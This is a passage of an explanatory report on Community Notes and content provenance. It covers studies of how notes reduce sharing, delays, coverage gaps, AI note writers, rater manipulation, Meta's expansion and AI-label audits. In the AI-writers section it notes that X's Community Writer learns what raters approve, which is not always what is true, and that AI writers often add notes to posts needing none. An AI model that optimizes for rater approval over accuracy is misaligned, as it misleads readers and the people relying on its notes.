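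Professional fact-checks can be even slower. Laprevotte cites a study of the 2022 US midterm elections in which the median fact-check came out four days after the story first appeared.

### What a note does to sharing

Nobody can observe how far a post would have spread without its note, so Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated it with a method called synthetic control. They followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, recording reposts, likes, replies and views every five minutes. For each of the 6,757 posts that displayed a note, they combined posts whose proposed notes had never been approved into a comparison with nearly the same history up to the moment the note appeared. If the real post then fell behind the comparison, the note was probably the reason.

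Over the next 48 hours, posts with notes gained 46.1 percent fewer reposts and 44.1 percent fewer likes than their stand-ins. Replies fell by 21.9 percent and views by only 13.5 percent, so most of the people who would have seen the post still saw it, but fewer passed it on. As a check, the researchers treated each note as if it had appeared an hour early and found no effect during that hour.

Reposts fell by 46 to 51 percent on posts with pictures or video, compared with 38 percent on posts with text alone. Notes that raised concerns about altered media were among those with the largest effects. These results are encouraging for using notes against synthetic media, though Slaughter and colleagues warn that the comparisons are only correlations.

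Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues used a different method, difference-in-differences. They paired each post that displayed a note with a similar post that didn't, and compared how reposting changed in the two groups after the note appeared. In an earlier version of the study, notes cut later reposts by an average of 62.0 percent. The final version, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (2026), reports 61.2 percent.

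Much of the gap between 46 and 62 percent arises because the estimates cover different periods. In the 2024 version, the estimated effect grew from about 25 percent for posts from the program's first month to about 70 percent 21 months after launch. For the four months that Slaughter and colleagues studied, it was between 46 and 55 percent. Two methods that rest on different assumptions give similar answers for the same period, which is good evidence that notes reduce sharing.

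### The arithmetic of delay

A note can't undo reposts that have already happened, so its overall effect depends on two numbers:

> cut in total reposts = share of reposts still to come × cut in those reposts

Suppose a note cuts later reposts by 46 percent. If 80 percent of the reposts come before the note, it can affect only the remaining 20 percent, and total reposts fall by about 9 percent (0.20 × 46). If only 40 percent come before it, the total falls by about 28 percent (0.60 × 46), three times as much. Better wording couldn't make up the difference, because even if the later note stopped all further sharing, it would cut the total by only 20 percent.

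Slaughter and colleagues found that notes cut reposts by 11.6 percent over a post's lifetime, which implies that about three-quarters of reposts came before the note. They also split the posts into four equal groups by how quickly the note appeared. The last column below follows from their figures.

| Note appeared after | Cut in later reposts | Cut in total reposts | Reposts that came before the note |
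|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | about 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | about 72% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | about 89% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | about 98% |

Speed may not explain the whole pattern, because posts that get a quick note may differ in other ways. Their errors may be easier to spot, for example. In the slowest group, views and replies grew faster after the note than the stand-ins predicted. A very late note may draw new attention to a post people had stopped looking at.

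Chuai and colleagues estimate that notes reduced total reposts by 15.3 percent. They calculate that the reduction would have been 53.1 percent if every note had appeared two hours after the post.

Matching an existing note to later copies of the same picture avoids the wait for a new note. A new copy has not been reposted yet, so a note that appears on it immediately could have its full effect.

### Why an earlier study found no clear effect

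Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, studied the launch of the whole program. Before the October 2022 launch, raters had already approved notes on some tweets, but most users couldn't see them. The researchers could therefore compare pre-launch and post-launch tweets that had approved notes, using tweets whose notes raters hadn't approved as the control group.

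The study found no evidence that the US launch had reduced engagement with misleading tweets in particular. After the launch, tweets with approved notes seemed to get 35.5 percent fewer retweets than they otherwise would have. But in a placebo test using the same comparison, tweets that contributors had described as *not* misleading showed a drop of 39.5 percent, although they displayed no notes. Something else had probably changed on the platform, which Elon Musk bought in the month of the launch.

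The launch study's result is compatible with the later findings. It counted all of a tweet's retweets, including those made before the note appeared, and the average note then took more than two days to appear. Under those conditions, the later studies suggest a total reduction of at most 12 to 15 percent. The launch study was too imprecise to detect an effect that small, since the 95 percent confidence interval around its 35.5 percent estimate ran from 11 to 53 percent. A note can therefore roughly halve the sharing that follows it while the program as a whole makes little visible difference.

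### Deleted posts and vanishing notes

Some people delete their posts after a note appears on them. Notes become visible at a score of 0.40, and posts whose notes scored just above and just below that threshold should otherwise be much alike. By comparing these posts, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues found in 2024 that a visible note raised the odds of deletion by 103.4 percent. JLU Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*, a summary of the final version, gives 94.3 percent. About 10 percent of posts without a visible note were deleted, and doubling those odds would raise the share to roughly 18 percent.

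Gao, Zhang and Rui made a similar comparison with posts from 2024 and 2025, described in INFORMS's *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (2026), and found a smaller effect. The University of Rochester reports that people were 32 percent more likely to delete their posts when the notes were public than when only contributors could see them.

Corrected authors don't seem to post less afterwards. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares 29,049 corrected posts with a similar number of matched posts whose notes never appeared. The estimated effect on how often the authors posted over the following four weeks was almost exactly zero. About a third of the corrected accounts had received more than one visible note, and together they received three-quarters of all the corrections.

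*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2 percent of displayed notes later disappeared. This happened more often on posts about politics or health, and less often on posts with pictures or video. De la Fuente and colleagues describe an influencer with more than 100,000 followers who claimed that Hurricane Milton was manufactured and urged followers to vote down the note disputing this. Ratings of "unhelpful" surged within an hour, and the note then disappeared.

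### How synthetic media fares

The studies of sharing mostly treat all misleading posts alike. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) separates synthetic media from the rest. Its dataset, CONVEX, pairs about 152,000 notes with the image and video posts they address, and runs to January 2026. Keyword searches and an AI model sorted the items into three categories. The researchers checked 600 items by hand and agreed with 87 to 95 percent of the labels, depending on the category.

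| | Miscaptioned | Edited | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of image items | 60.2% | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Share of video items | 75.6% | 9.3% | 12.8% |
| Virality ratio, images | 0.91 | 1.02 | 1.56 |
| Virality ratio, videos | 0.97 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| Median hours to first note, images | 9.4 | 8.5 | 11.7 |
| Median hours to first note, videos | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| Chance of agreement, images | 28.4% | 30.4% | 30.5% |
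| Chance of agreement, videos | 29.5% | 29.9% | 36.2% |

The virality ratio is a category's share of viral posts divided by its share of all posts in the data. A post counts as viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1 percent for the month. A ratio of 1.56 for AI-generated images means that their share of viral posts is 56 percent larger than their share of all posts.

Real footage with a false caption is still by far the most common problem, but the number of AI-generated items is growing quickly. This is especially true of videos, which jumped in number after the release of generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1.

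A first note takes about two hours longer to appear on AI-generated videos than on miscaptioned ones. AI-generated posts get more likes but fewer replies and reposts than other misleading posts, so fewer people are arguing about them, which may partly explain the delay. Miscaptioned footage is often part of an ongoing dispute, which gives someone a motive to look for the original. A newly generated video also has no earlier copy to find.

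Once someone writes a note on an AI-generated video, raters are more likely to reach a verdict. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest this is because the videos contain visible flaws that anyone can check, and because contributors increasingly back up their notes with results from AI tools. Raters also have a narrower question to decide. They can accept that a clip is synthetic without giving up any political opinion, while a note about what real footage shows may be central to a political argument. The advantage almost vanishes for images, so it does not hold for synthetic media in general.

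"Agreement" here includes agreement that a note is unhelpful, so fewer than 36 percent of the AI-generated videos will have displayed a note. Chrysidis and colleagues also describe the agreement as quicker, but they measured speed in notes rather than hours. AI-generated videos needed an average of 1.26 notes before one got a verdict, compared with 1.41 for miscaptioned videos.

A more serious limitation is that CONVEX contains only posts that someone wrote a note on and that were still online when the researchers collected them. A synthetic video that fooled everyone isn't in the data. The synthetic videos that were caught may be the easy cases, which would make agreement look more common than it is. If contributors tend to overlook AI-generated posts until they become popular, the data will also contain too many popular ones, which could skew the virality figures.

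The tools that contributors cite are also worse at detecting newer AI-generated images. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six systems on about 21,700 images from the dataset, half of them AI-generated and half real. RINE, a specialised detector, caught 74.7 percent of the AI-generated images from early 2023 but only 39.3 percent of those from late 2025. The rate for Gemma 3, a general-purpose model, fell from 82.2 to 62.2 percent. The tested version of Grok, the AI system that notes on images mention most often, caught about half of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged about a fifth of the real ones. Newer models may do better, but they will also have to detect images from newer generators. When raters of both parties approve a note because it links to a Grok reply, they are all relying on the same error-prone source.

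### Posts that never get a note

Most of the posts that AFP had fact-checked on Instagram and X got no note at all, so the speed of notes made no difference to them. Indicator found notes on 20.5 percent of the AFP-checked posts on X but only 3.0 percent of those on Instagram. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

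Meta replied by pointing to its larger daily number of labels and said that its notes are newer than X's and need time to establish themselves. The posts AFP chose also aren't a random sample of misleading posts. Still, 3 percent is very low, given that a professional had already published the evidence a contributor would need for each post.

Coverage can also be poor in emergencies. De la Fuente and colleagues examined 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which struck the US in the fall of 2024. The posts had more than 111 million views in total. Only five of them (10 percent) displayed a note, after a median of 46 hours, though the delay figure is uncertain with so few posts. If each note cut total reposts by 4.3 percent, as in the 23–47 hour group above, and all 50 posts were equally popular, notes would have reduced sharing across the whole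 sample by about 0.4 percent.

Half of the hurricane posts without a visible note had at least one proposed note that hadn't won enough support. Proposed notes were rarer after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Of 50 popular posts with false claims about the gunman's identity, just over 20 percent displayed a note, and fewer than 15 percent of the rest had a proposed one. A faster scoring rule might have helped with the hurricane posts, but after the shooting the main problem was that too few people wrote notes.

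The requirement for agreement makes it harder to publish notes on divisive subjects. ISD's analysts reviewed the 25 proposed notes about the 2024 US elections that had drawn the most votes. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and within X's standards, but X had published only two of those. Their judgment is open to challenge, but the rest of their data fits the same pattern. About half of some 27,000 published notes dealt with soft news such as entertainment and lifestyle. Notes on conspiracy theories mostly addressed fringe beliefs such as a flat earth, while claims of a stolen election were less likely to get a note.

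De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that notes are widely trusted partly because they avoid such subjects. If so, wider coverage would reduce that trust.

### Reusing notes and publishing them sooner

Platforms can widen coverage by reusing notes that raters have already approved. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, searched Bluesky, a rival network to X, for 340 claims that had received notes on X in one week of May 2026. They found 140 of the claims, in 916 matches between a claim and a post. In 48 percent of these matches, the note already existed when the Bluesky post went up, so it could have appeared immediately. For the rest, the median wait would have been about half a day.

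The study's automated system for finding such matches was right 72.6 percent of the time, so more than one label in four would have been wrong. Because the study was about text, it left out claims that depended on a picture or video. Synthetic media would need image matching like that already used by X, but working across companies.

Another approach is to change the rule for publishing notes. X's scorer holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte found that 44.3 percent of older notes with good ratings, but too few to be published, received no more from established raters after the first day.

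Laprevotte's proposal, from November 2026, is to publish by precedent. A note would appear once its ratings were at least as strong as those behind notes that X had published before. The rule uses eight measures, four for each side of the viewpoint scale: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters from the far end of that side. A new note has to meet these conditions:

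- It equals or beats at least five previously published notes on all eight measures.
- No note that raters rejected equals or beats it on all eight.
- Its total support is worth at least about eight typical ratings.
- It would still qualify after one more strongly negative rating from either side.

The earlier notes can be on any subject, because the rule compares only the ratings.

Laprevotte replayed X's notes from November 2025 to August 2026 in order. The new rule would have published 105,019 of them, compared with X's 91,670, including three-quarters of those X published. Publishing every note selected by either rule would have produced 39.2 percent more notes than X's rule alone. When both rules published a note, the new rule did so a median of 0.9 hours earlier. The mean gain was 9.3 hours, because the slowest notes gained the most.

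Saving less than an hour is a small gain when the typical delay is more than 15 hours, so the main benefit would be the additional notes. These had an 85.8 percent favorable rating from users who saw notes at random, somewhat below the 90.8 percent for all the notes X published. About a third of the additional notes would no longer qualify by the time X locked their status, so X would need to keep checking them.

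In Laprevotte's simulations, the rule also reduced the share of targeted notes that one established account could suppress, from 24.4 percent under X's rule to 5.6 percent. But it let five accounts working together get 17.7 percent of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0 percent. A replay also can't show how raters would behave once the additional notes were public.

### Data that would settle the dispute

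Outsiders can't repeat these studies on Meta's apps or TikTok, which don't release the data that X does. Even X's data can't show how many misleading posts went without a note, and Slaughter and colleagues say they couldn't estimate the number.

To measure coverage, a platform could draw a random sample of posts, weighted by views, and have independent checkers judge them without knowing which had notes. The platform would need to include posts that their authors later deleted, and record whether each picture or video was synthetic, miscaptioned or neither. Hourly view counts would show what share of the people who saw a misleading post saw it with a correction attached. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, who studied deletion, would also need the time of each deletion, since X told them only whether a post was gone.

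Measuring the effect of speed calls for an experiment, because posts that get quick notes differ from posts that get slow ones. X could apply the precedent rule to a random half of the notes that qualify under it and leave the other half to its current system. No post would get its note later than it does now, and the difference in reposts between the two groups would measure the effect of the earlier and additional notes.

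## Who is the crowd, and can it be captured?

Publishing notes sooner would show readers more of the crowd's work, but AI systems now write more than half of the notes that X publishes, and human raters decide which notes appear. It is therefore no longer clear who the crowd is, or how hard it would be for a company, a government or an organized group to take control of what it publishes.

### How AI came to write half the notes

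X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes on September 2, 2025. In an early count published in Columbia Journalism Review, Columbia University's Tow Center found that eight AI accounts were writing between 5 and 10 percent of the notes that became visible each day. By mid-November, the most prolific contributor was a bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle, according to *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025). The AI share of published notes had reached about 23 percent when Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) predicted in *Briefing* that it would pass half by December. In May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of visible notes over three weeks, according to Indicator.

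Indicator described the people behind these accounts as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". But Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run Community Notes, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a single AI system, X's own Community Writer, wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of published ones between June 2 and 29, 2026. On 42 percent of the posts with a published note, no person had proposed a note, while on 30 percent no AI system had. The Community Writer drafts notes but doesn't choose which ones users see.

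### How an AI writer earns its place

Anyone with a verified email address and phone number can register an AI writer, which fetches posts and submits notes through an interface for outside software. At first raters don't see its notes, and X tests the 50 most recent ones automatically. At least 95 percent must have working links, and at least 98 percent must pass a check for harassment and abuse. A model trained on past ratings then scores each note on whether it addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30 percent must score above the weakest fifth of published notes, and no more than 30 percent may score below the weakest twentieth. The last test is fairly lenient, and none of the tests checks whether a note is true. Of the 65 accounts that started this process, 32 went on to submit notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active.

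After that, the number of notes a writer may submit depends on its results:

> hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) ÷ all notes counted

An AI writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that raters approve minus the number they reject, divided by the number it submits. A hit rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent eventually allows the maximum of 500. For example, a writer that submits 200 notes has a hit rate of 10 percent if raters approve 30 and reject 10, and 20 percent if they approve 44 and reject 4. A writer with eight rejections among its last ten verdicts may submit only two notes a day. These limits are stricter than those for people. Among human notes with enough ratings to count, raters approve 10.4 percent and reject 9.0 percent. That is a hit rate of 1.4 percent, which would limit an AI writer to about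 five notes a day.

The maximum seems to apply to each account, and the Community Writer has several accounts. It submitted notes on about 1,400 posts a day in June.

AI writers must choose from lists of posts that X gives them, while people can write notes on any post. The lists contain posts on which users have requested a note or asked something like "@grok is this true?", and writers with better records get longer lists. For each promising post, the Community Writer has two versions of Grok research the claim and draft notes. Other models discard drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. Once a note is up for rating, the system checks the results every minute and may withdraw the note after as few as three ratings.

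An AI note is labeled on the rating screen and needs the same approval from people of differing viewpoints as any other note. The company's models can propose and withdraw notes, but they can't publish one without the raters' approval.

### Do raters prefer AI notes?

Purnell (2026) analyzed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026 in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, written for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation. X published 18.0 percent of the AI notes and 8.9 percent of the human ones. Among notes that reached a verdict, raters approved 88.8 percent of the AI notes and 68.5 percent of the human ones.

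For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI note writer and ran it on X for three months from November 2025. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. At first sight, the human notes did better, as X published 18.0 percent of them and 13.1 percent of the AI notes.

The two results are compatible. Purnell compared human and AI notes on different posts, and the AI writers probably had an easier task because they work from lists of posts that users have already flagged. In the field test, both kinds of note were on the same posts, but the human note usually came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, against 22 for AI notes, and X's scoring holds back notes with few ratings.

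Li and Bakker looked at the 108,169 individual ratings to remove this head start. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. Their estimates imply an advantage of only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters, which matters because a note needs support from both sides. They also rescored the notes using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, but the difference in how many would have been published was not statistically significant. People who rated an AI note and a human note on the same post gave both the same rating 71 percent of the time.

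Raters therefore seem to find AI notes at least as acceptable as human ones, and perhaps slightly better. Neither study checked whether the notes were true. In the field test, the AI notes cited more reputable sources, while 18.7 percent of the human notes linked to X itself.

The AI writers' most obvious fault is correcting things that need no correction. In Purnell's data, half of the unhelpful ratings of AI notes included "note not needed". One note correctly explained where a meme character came from, but the post was only a joke.

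Synthetic media may be another weak point for AI writers. They labeled 39.4 percent of the posts they wrote about as manipulated media, compared with 13.3 percent for people. But on posts about AI-generated content, Li and Bakker's AI writer had little or no advantage over people. It couldn't run a reverse image search or check for a watermark, and Li and Bakker suggest adding both.

### Machine drafts, human suggestions

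In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which were meant to combine the strengths of people and AI. An established note writer flags a post and Grok drafts a note. Contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, and the system selects which changes to include in the next version.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions of collaborative notes that existed by early May. The suggestions improved the notes, with final versions scoring higher than first drafts. Still, raters judged only 1.8 percent of collaborative notes good enough to publish, compared with 14.1 percent of notes written by AI alone and 9.0 percent of notes written by people alone.

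A shortage of raters seems to be a large part of the problem. A collaborative note had a median of five raters across all its versions, compared with 23 for an ordinary human note. Each new version starts without the previous version's ratings, and only 40.9 percent of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying some earlier ratings forward.

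The feature mostly attracted veterans, even though suggesting an edit is easier than writing a note. About 83 percent of the raters had already earned the right to write notes, and their views were more polarized than those of other raters. About one suggestion in twenty objected to using AI at all, and the system rarely acted on those. The feature did reach neglected posts, since 76.5 percent of the posts involved had no other proposed note.

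### Is it still the community's system?

On this view, the community's main power was always choosing what to publish, and it still has that power, just as a newspaper editor who writes none of the articles still controls what the paper prints. Users' requests determine which posts the AI writers see, and anyone who dislikes an AI note can vote it down or write a better one. People also have more notes to choose from. Miller and colleagues report that X was publishing 86 percent more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. The Community Writer also uses volunteers' time well, since it produced 52 percent of published notes in June with 22 percent of the ratings.

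The opposing view is that raters lose much of that control when one supplier writes most of the notes, because they can choose only among the notes that get written. The Community Writer's models learn from past ratings what raters are likely to approve, which isn't always what is true. A flaw in one system could appear in thousands of notes, and a rater who checked one of them by asking Grok would be consulting much the same model that wrote it. The company also has interests at stake, for example when a misleading post is about X or its owner.

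The two sides interpret the same figure differently. Miller and colleagues think that when a post has only AI notes, people saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. That must often be true, but a person who finds a note already in place may also decide it is too late to compete. When the Community Writer and another writer both had a note on a post, the Community Writer's came first 60 percent of the time.

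It is fair to call the system "community-approved", but no longer "community-written". The argument from legitimacy still holds reasonably well, because people who usually disagree must still endorse each note. The argument from local knowledge is weakened more, because an AI writer can search the web but can't go to the railway bridge in Lancaster and photograph it. The posts that only people wrote notes about are therefore valuable, and a healthy system would need to keep those people interested.

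### Fewer people writing

Community Notes contributors were already losing interest before AI arrived. Indicator (2025) found that they wrote 26 percent fewer notes in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, and that the number of people writing each month fell by 8.4 percent. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that the share of new authors still active six months after their first note fell from 63 percent in early 2023 to 44 percent in late 2024.

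AI writers appeared only in September 2025, so they can't have caused most of this. Discouragement is a likelier cause. Laprevotte cites research showing that people whose first note is published are far more likely to write again, and X publishes only about one note in ten. Japan fits this explanation. Its contributors get their notes approved far more often than contributors worldwide do on average, and the number writing in Japanese grew by 8 percent in 2025.

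It is harder to tell whether AI writers now drive people away. Purnell found that people kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month through March 2026, and concluded that AI was adding to human work without displacing it. But AI wrote a much smaller share of notes in that period. Purnell thought the share might reach 10 to 20 percent by the middle of the year, and the Community Writer alone wrote 41 percent in June.

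Losing raters would be worse than losing writers, because software can replace what writers produce, but the system's claim to represent a community depends on its raters. A smaller pool of raters is also easier to capture.

### How a minority of raters can hide notes

Outsiders can't tell from X's data whether someone who votes down a good note is malicious, partisan or mistaken, so Truong and colleagues simulated the raters. They gave 20,000 simulated notes a known level of helpfulness, had the 10,750 raters judge them, and ran X's actual scoring code on the ratings.

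Even when every rater was honest, the program typically failed to publish 40 percent or more of the notes that deserved publication. The researchers then added raters who deliberately voted down good notes from one political side. When these raters made up about 20 percent of the total, they suppressed every good note from that side and did not affect the other side's notes. If the honest raters were polarized or chose notes by political side, as few as 5 percent of raters could suppress 90 percent of the notes they targeted.

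X filters out raters who often disagree with the outcome, which works against a few saboteurs. Once there are enough saboteurs to change the outcomes, their ratings match those outcomes and the filter no longer catches them.

These are simulations. In X's data, 5 percent of the 1.15 million raters would be nearly 58,000 accounts, and few groups could organize that many to silence a whole political side. Hiding a single note takes far fewer accounts, because many notes get only a couple of dozen ratings. The influencer who urged followers to vote down a note about Hurricane Milton needed no fake accounts, so checking that each rater is a real person would not have helped.

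Promoting a bad note is harder because it needs approval from both sides, but it is possible. Laprevotte cites work showing that accounts can feign disagreement with one another and then agree on a chosen note.

To defend against such an attack, a platform can watch for a sudden fall in published notes from one side. In the simulations, the share of targeted notes that were published fell from about 20 percent to about 1 percent. The platform would need an independent way to classify the notes, because the program's own estimates of their leaning become unreliable during an attack. It can also encourage people to rate notes from every side. Asking randomly chosen users for ratings, as X already does for some notes, seems especially promising because an organized group can't decide which notes its members will see.

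Some defenses against one kind of manipulation make another kind easier. Laprevotte's precedent rule makes it much harder for one account to hide a note but easier for five accounts to promote one. A platform therefore has to decide whether it is worse to wrongly hide a note or to wrongly promote one.

Meta admits people from its waitlist gradually and at random, which makes it harder for an organized group to get in together. Meta says it has found no coordinated manipulation, but outsiders can't check this claim.

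### Where the Oversight Board would withhold notes

A system that works tolerably in the United States could do harm elsewhere. Meta asked its Oversight Board which countries it should leave out when it took community notes abroad. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, from March 2026, neither endorses nor opposes the expansion, but it would withhold notes, at least at first, from countries with:

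- a repressive government and weak civil society, until Meta shows that it can protect contributors' identities
- a history of large, coordinated disinformation networks, until data show that Meta's safeguards work
- a current crisis or a protracted conflict
- persistent obstacles to internet access, including government shutdowns

It would also delay notes where Meta can't support the languages people use, and before major elections if testing showed that the safeguards were too weak. It gives more weight to harm that notes might cause than to harm they might fail to prevent.

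The first condition has a drawback, which the board acknowledges. People under a repressive government have few ways to contradict official claims, and notes could give them another if contributors stayed anonymous. But a contributor whose identity leaked could go to prison, so it is reasonable to make Meta prove first that its protections work.

### One scale for several divisions

The board's most interesting objection is to the single scale of viewpoints in X's scoring formula, which Meta took as its starting point. That scale needn't be political. An expert told the board that in some countries it might reflect a taste for memes or loyalty to a soccer star. In the soccer case, notes would need approval from both the player's fans and the player's critics, and the division that leads to violence might have no effect on which notes are approved.

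Even if the program finds the main political division, it can miss a smaller group. Suppose two rival camps each supply 45 percent of a note's raters and a minority supplies the other 10 percent. The note repeats a false rumor about the minority. As in the earlier example, the overall mean is 0.3, a note needs an intercept of 0.40, and the penalties are left aside. Both camps rate the note 0.8, which is 0.5 above the mean. Everyone in the minority rates it 0, which is 0.3 below. With the camps at opposite ends of the scale and the minority in the middle, the intercept is the average of these differences:

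> 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.42

The note appears because a shared prejudice bridges the two camps. The board says a group of South Asian organizations gave it some evidence of this kind of majority rule in notes on X in India, though the board couldn't tell how common the problem is.

A second scale could have the minority at one end and everyone else at the other. The intercept would then be 0.1, the midpoint between 0.5 and −0.3, and the note would stay hidden. Experts told the board that no technical obstacle prevents such a design. But fewer notes would appear, because each added scale gives another group something close to a veto over true notes as well as false ones.

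Some experts also defended the single scale, saying it was meant only to find limited areas of agreement, which can be useful in a society with many divisions. That seems right for a note that merely gives the date of an old video, but it is much less reassuring for notes about an ethnic or religious group, especially one with few members among the raters.

### Meta's test in Latin America

Six months later Meta began its first test abroad, in 16 countries. It had announced the test by September 9, according to *Meta anuncia que começou a testar suas 'Notas da Comunidade'* (2026), an AFP report in Estado de Minas. Mündges notes that all 16 countries are Spanish-speaking. Hutchinson's *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America* (2026) lists Mexico, Argentina, El Salvador and Venezuela among them.

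The board asked for testing before any launch, and Meta is following that part of its advice by not displaying notes yet. Including Venezuela is harder to reconcile with the board's opinion, given the country's long record of jailing government critics. Hiding the notes doesn't remove the danger to contributors, because Meta's records could expose them as soon as they sign up and start work.

Spanish is one of the six languages Meta's system already supported, so these countries are a sensible place to start. Starting there doesn't fully address the board's concern about language, since millions of people in Mexico speak an Indigenous language.

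Meta has told the board that it doesn't plan to let AI systems submit notes, though contributors may use AI to help write them. Requiring human submission avoids the concentration seen on X, but it also means Meta can't use AI writers to make up for a shortage of volunteers. In September 2025, Meta was publishing only about 6 percent of proposed notes in the United States. If volunteers in Latin America are scarce or have little success, professional fact-checkers will be even more important there, and Meta's plan to move away from them will be riskier.

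### Unpaid work

Replacing paid fact-checkers with volunteers also saves a platform money. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, and Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator argued in a comment to the Oversight Board that writing and rating notes is unpaid "data labor" that benefits platforms. They warned that much of this work could fall on journalists, experts and marginalized communities.

By Purnell's figures, raters on X spent about 840,000 hours on the notes from those seven months, assuming each rating took a minute and a half. That is roughly the working time of 700 full-time employees, and at $15 an hour it would have cost $12.6 million. These estimates exclude the time people spent writing notes.

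The obvious reply to the charge of exploitation is that nobody has to take part. Wikipedia's editors are also unpaid, and few people think the encyclopedia exploits them. Many contributors presumably enjoy correcting falsehoods, and the public benefits.

The comparison with Wikipedia was stronger before AI writers arrived. A nonprofit runs Wikipedia, whereas X is a business, and its staff now use Community Notes data to train a special version of Grok, so volunteers' ratings help improve a commercial AI model. X also forbids outsiders to use its interface or content to train foundation models. In return, X publishes the ratings and has released the Community Writer's code for anyone to use, which is more than Meta offers its contributors.

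Paying raters would answer the objection to unpaid work, but it could make capture easier, because the payments would probably attract puppeteers, as Idena's rewards did. The money might be better spent on the fact-checkers and local reporters whose work the notes cite. A platform could also show volunteers what their ratings achieved and tell them plainly when it uses those ratings to train a model.

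## Do origin records survive sharing and resist forgery?

Viewers don't have to wait for volunteers to produce a Content Credential, and nobody can vote it down. But it helps viewers only if it survives the upload and the platform shows it, and they can trust it only if forgers can't get valid credentials for fakes.

### Two audits of AI labels

In the fall of 2025, Indicator tested whether Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube were keeping their promises to label AI-generated content. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators, and TikTok labeled videos from its in-app AI tool but no others.

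Indicator repeated the test in the spring of 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67 percent of what Indicator posted, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that hadn't improved. These should have been easy cases, because the files came from large companies that support labeling, while a forger could pick a tool that leaves no mark.

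Many of the failures came from mismatched formats, according to IPTC. OpenAI and Google both use Content Credentials to state that a file is AI-generated, but they follow different versions of the standard. Meta AI puts the same statement in ordinary photo metadata, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Each platform reads only some of these formats.

| Generator | Where it puts the mark | LinkedIn labels it? | Pinterest labels it? | Instagram labels it? |
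|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Content Credential | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |
| Google | Content Credential, in a more complex form | Yes | No | Apparently not |
| Meta AI | Ordinary metadata | No | Yes | Sometimes |

LinkedIn and Pinterest could each read the marks of two of the three generators, which probably explains why both scored 67 percent. IPTC recommends that every generator write both kinds of mark. That would be an easy improvement, but ordinary metadata is unsigned, so anyone could add Meta's tag to a genuine photograph. A platform that relied on the tag might label it AI-generated.

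With so many gaps in labeling, a missing label is only weak evidence that a recording is authentic. The earlier feed had 1,000 recordings, 50 of them synthetic. A platform that labeled 67 percent of the synthetic ones would leave about 17 unlabeled, so 1.7 percent of its unlabeled recordings would be synthetic. At Instagram's rate, 4.3 percent would be, only slightly below the 5 percent in the whole feed. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that every fake comes from one of the three companies in the audit.

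### Records that never reach the viewer

Some generators write no origin record. Midjourney, a popular image generator, still embedded none in August 2026 and had set no date to start, according to *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next* (Katz, 2026). Katz works for Encypher, which sells provenance technology. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 38 percent of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18 percent used C2PA-type labels.

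Other records disappear during upload, when a platform compresses the file and discards its metadata. As of April 2026, a photograph signed by a Leica M11-P lost its record on most social platforms, according to Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* (2026). Indicator tested only AI content, so its audits don't show how often this happens to camera records. The loss is arguably worse for camera records, because it takes away a photojournalist's proof that a picture is genuine, whereas losing an AI generator's record leaves one more fake unlabeled.

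C2PA says its design does not stop someone from removing a record completely. Backup watermarks and fingerprints help only if the platform checks for them.

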